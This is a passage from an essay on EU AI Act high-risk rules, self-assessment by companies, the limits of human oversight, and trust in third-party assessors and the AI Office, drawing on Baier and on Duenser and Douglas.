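The high-risk rules will leave gaps even after they start to apply. They will cover systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies will also do much of the assessment themselves. Apart from AI in regulated products, the regulation lists only biometric systems and emotion recognition as areas where outside bodies can become official assessors, so a company that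 sells software for screening job applicants will generally assess its own product. An ordinary calendar assistant is not a high-risk system, so the rules would do little to help the woman who missed her appointment.

Nobody yet knows from experience whether the postponed duties work. The studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that oversight will often fail if it depends on one person reading plausible output, however well the law describes that person's duties. Many organisations already rely on such people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

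Outside checks also move trust to the checkers. A patient who relies on a certified diagnostic system counts on the assessor to have been competent, honest and independent of the company. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, call this procedural trust and say that it can develop when both sides accept the system of control as legitimate. They also warn that controls can make people think less of those being controlled, who may seem to behave well only because somebody is watching. On Baier's account, people can rely on a company that behaves well only for this reason, but they should not trust it.

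The patient will probably give the assessor no more thought than Baier's passengers gave the pilot, and she cannot repeat the assessment herself. Baier knew that inspectors need inspecting too, and preferred to design institutions that give the people in them reasons to behave well. The 2026 regulation does a little of this. When the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, decides that a company it supervises has broken the rules, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. Journalists, rival companies and the people affected can then judge the AI Office's decisions as well as the company's conduct.
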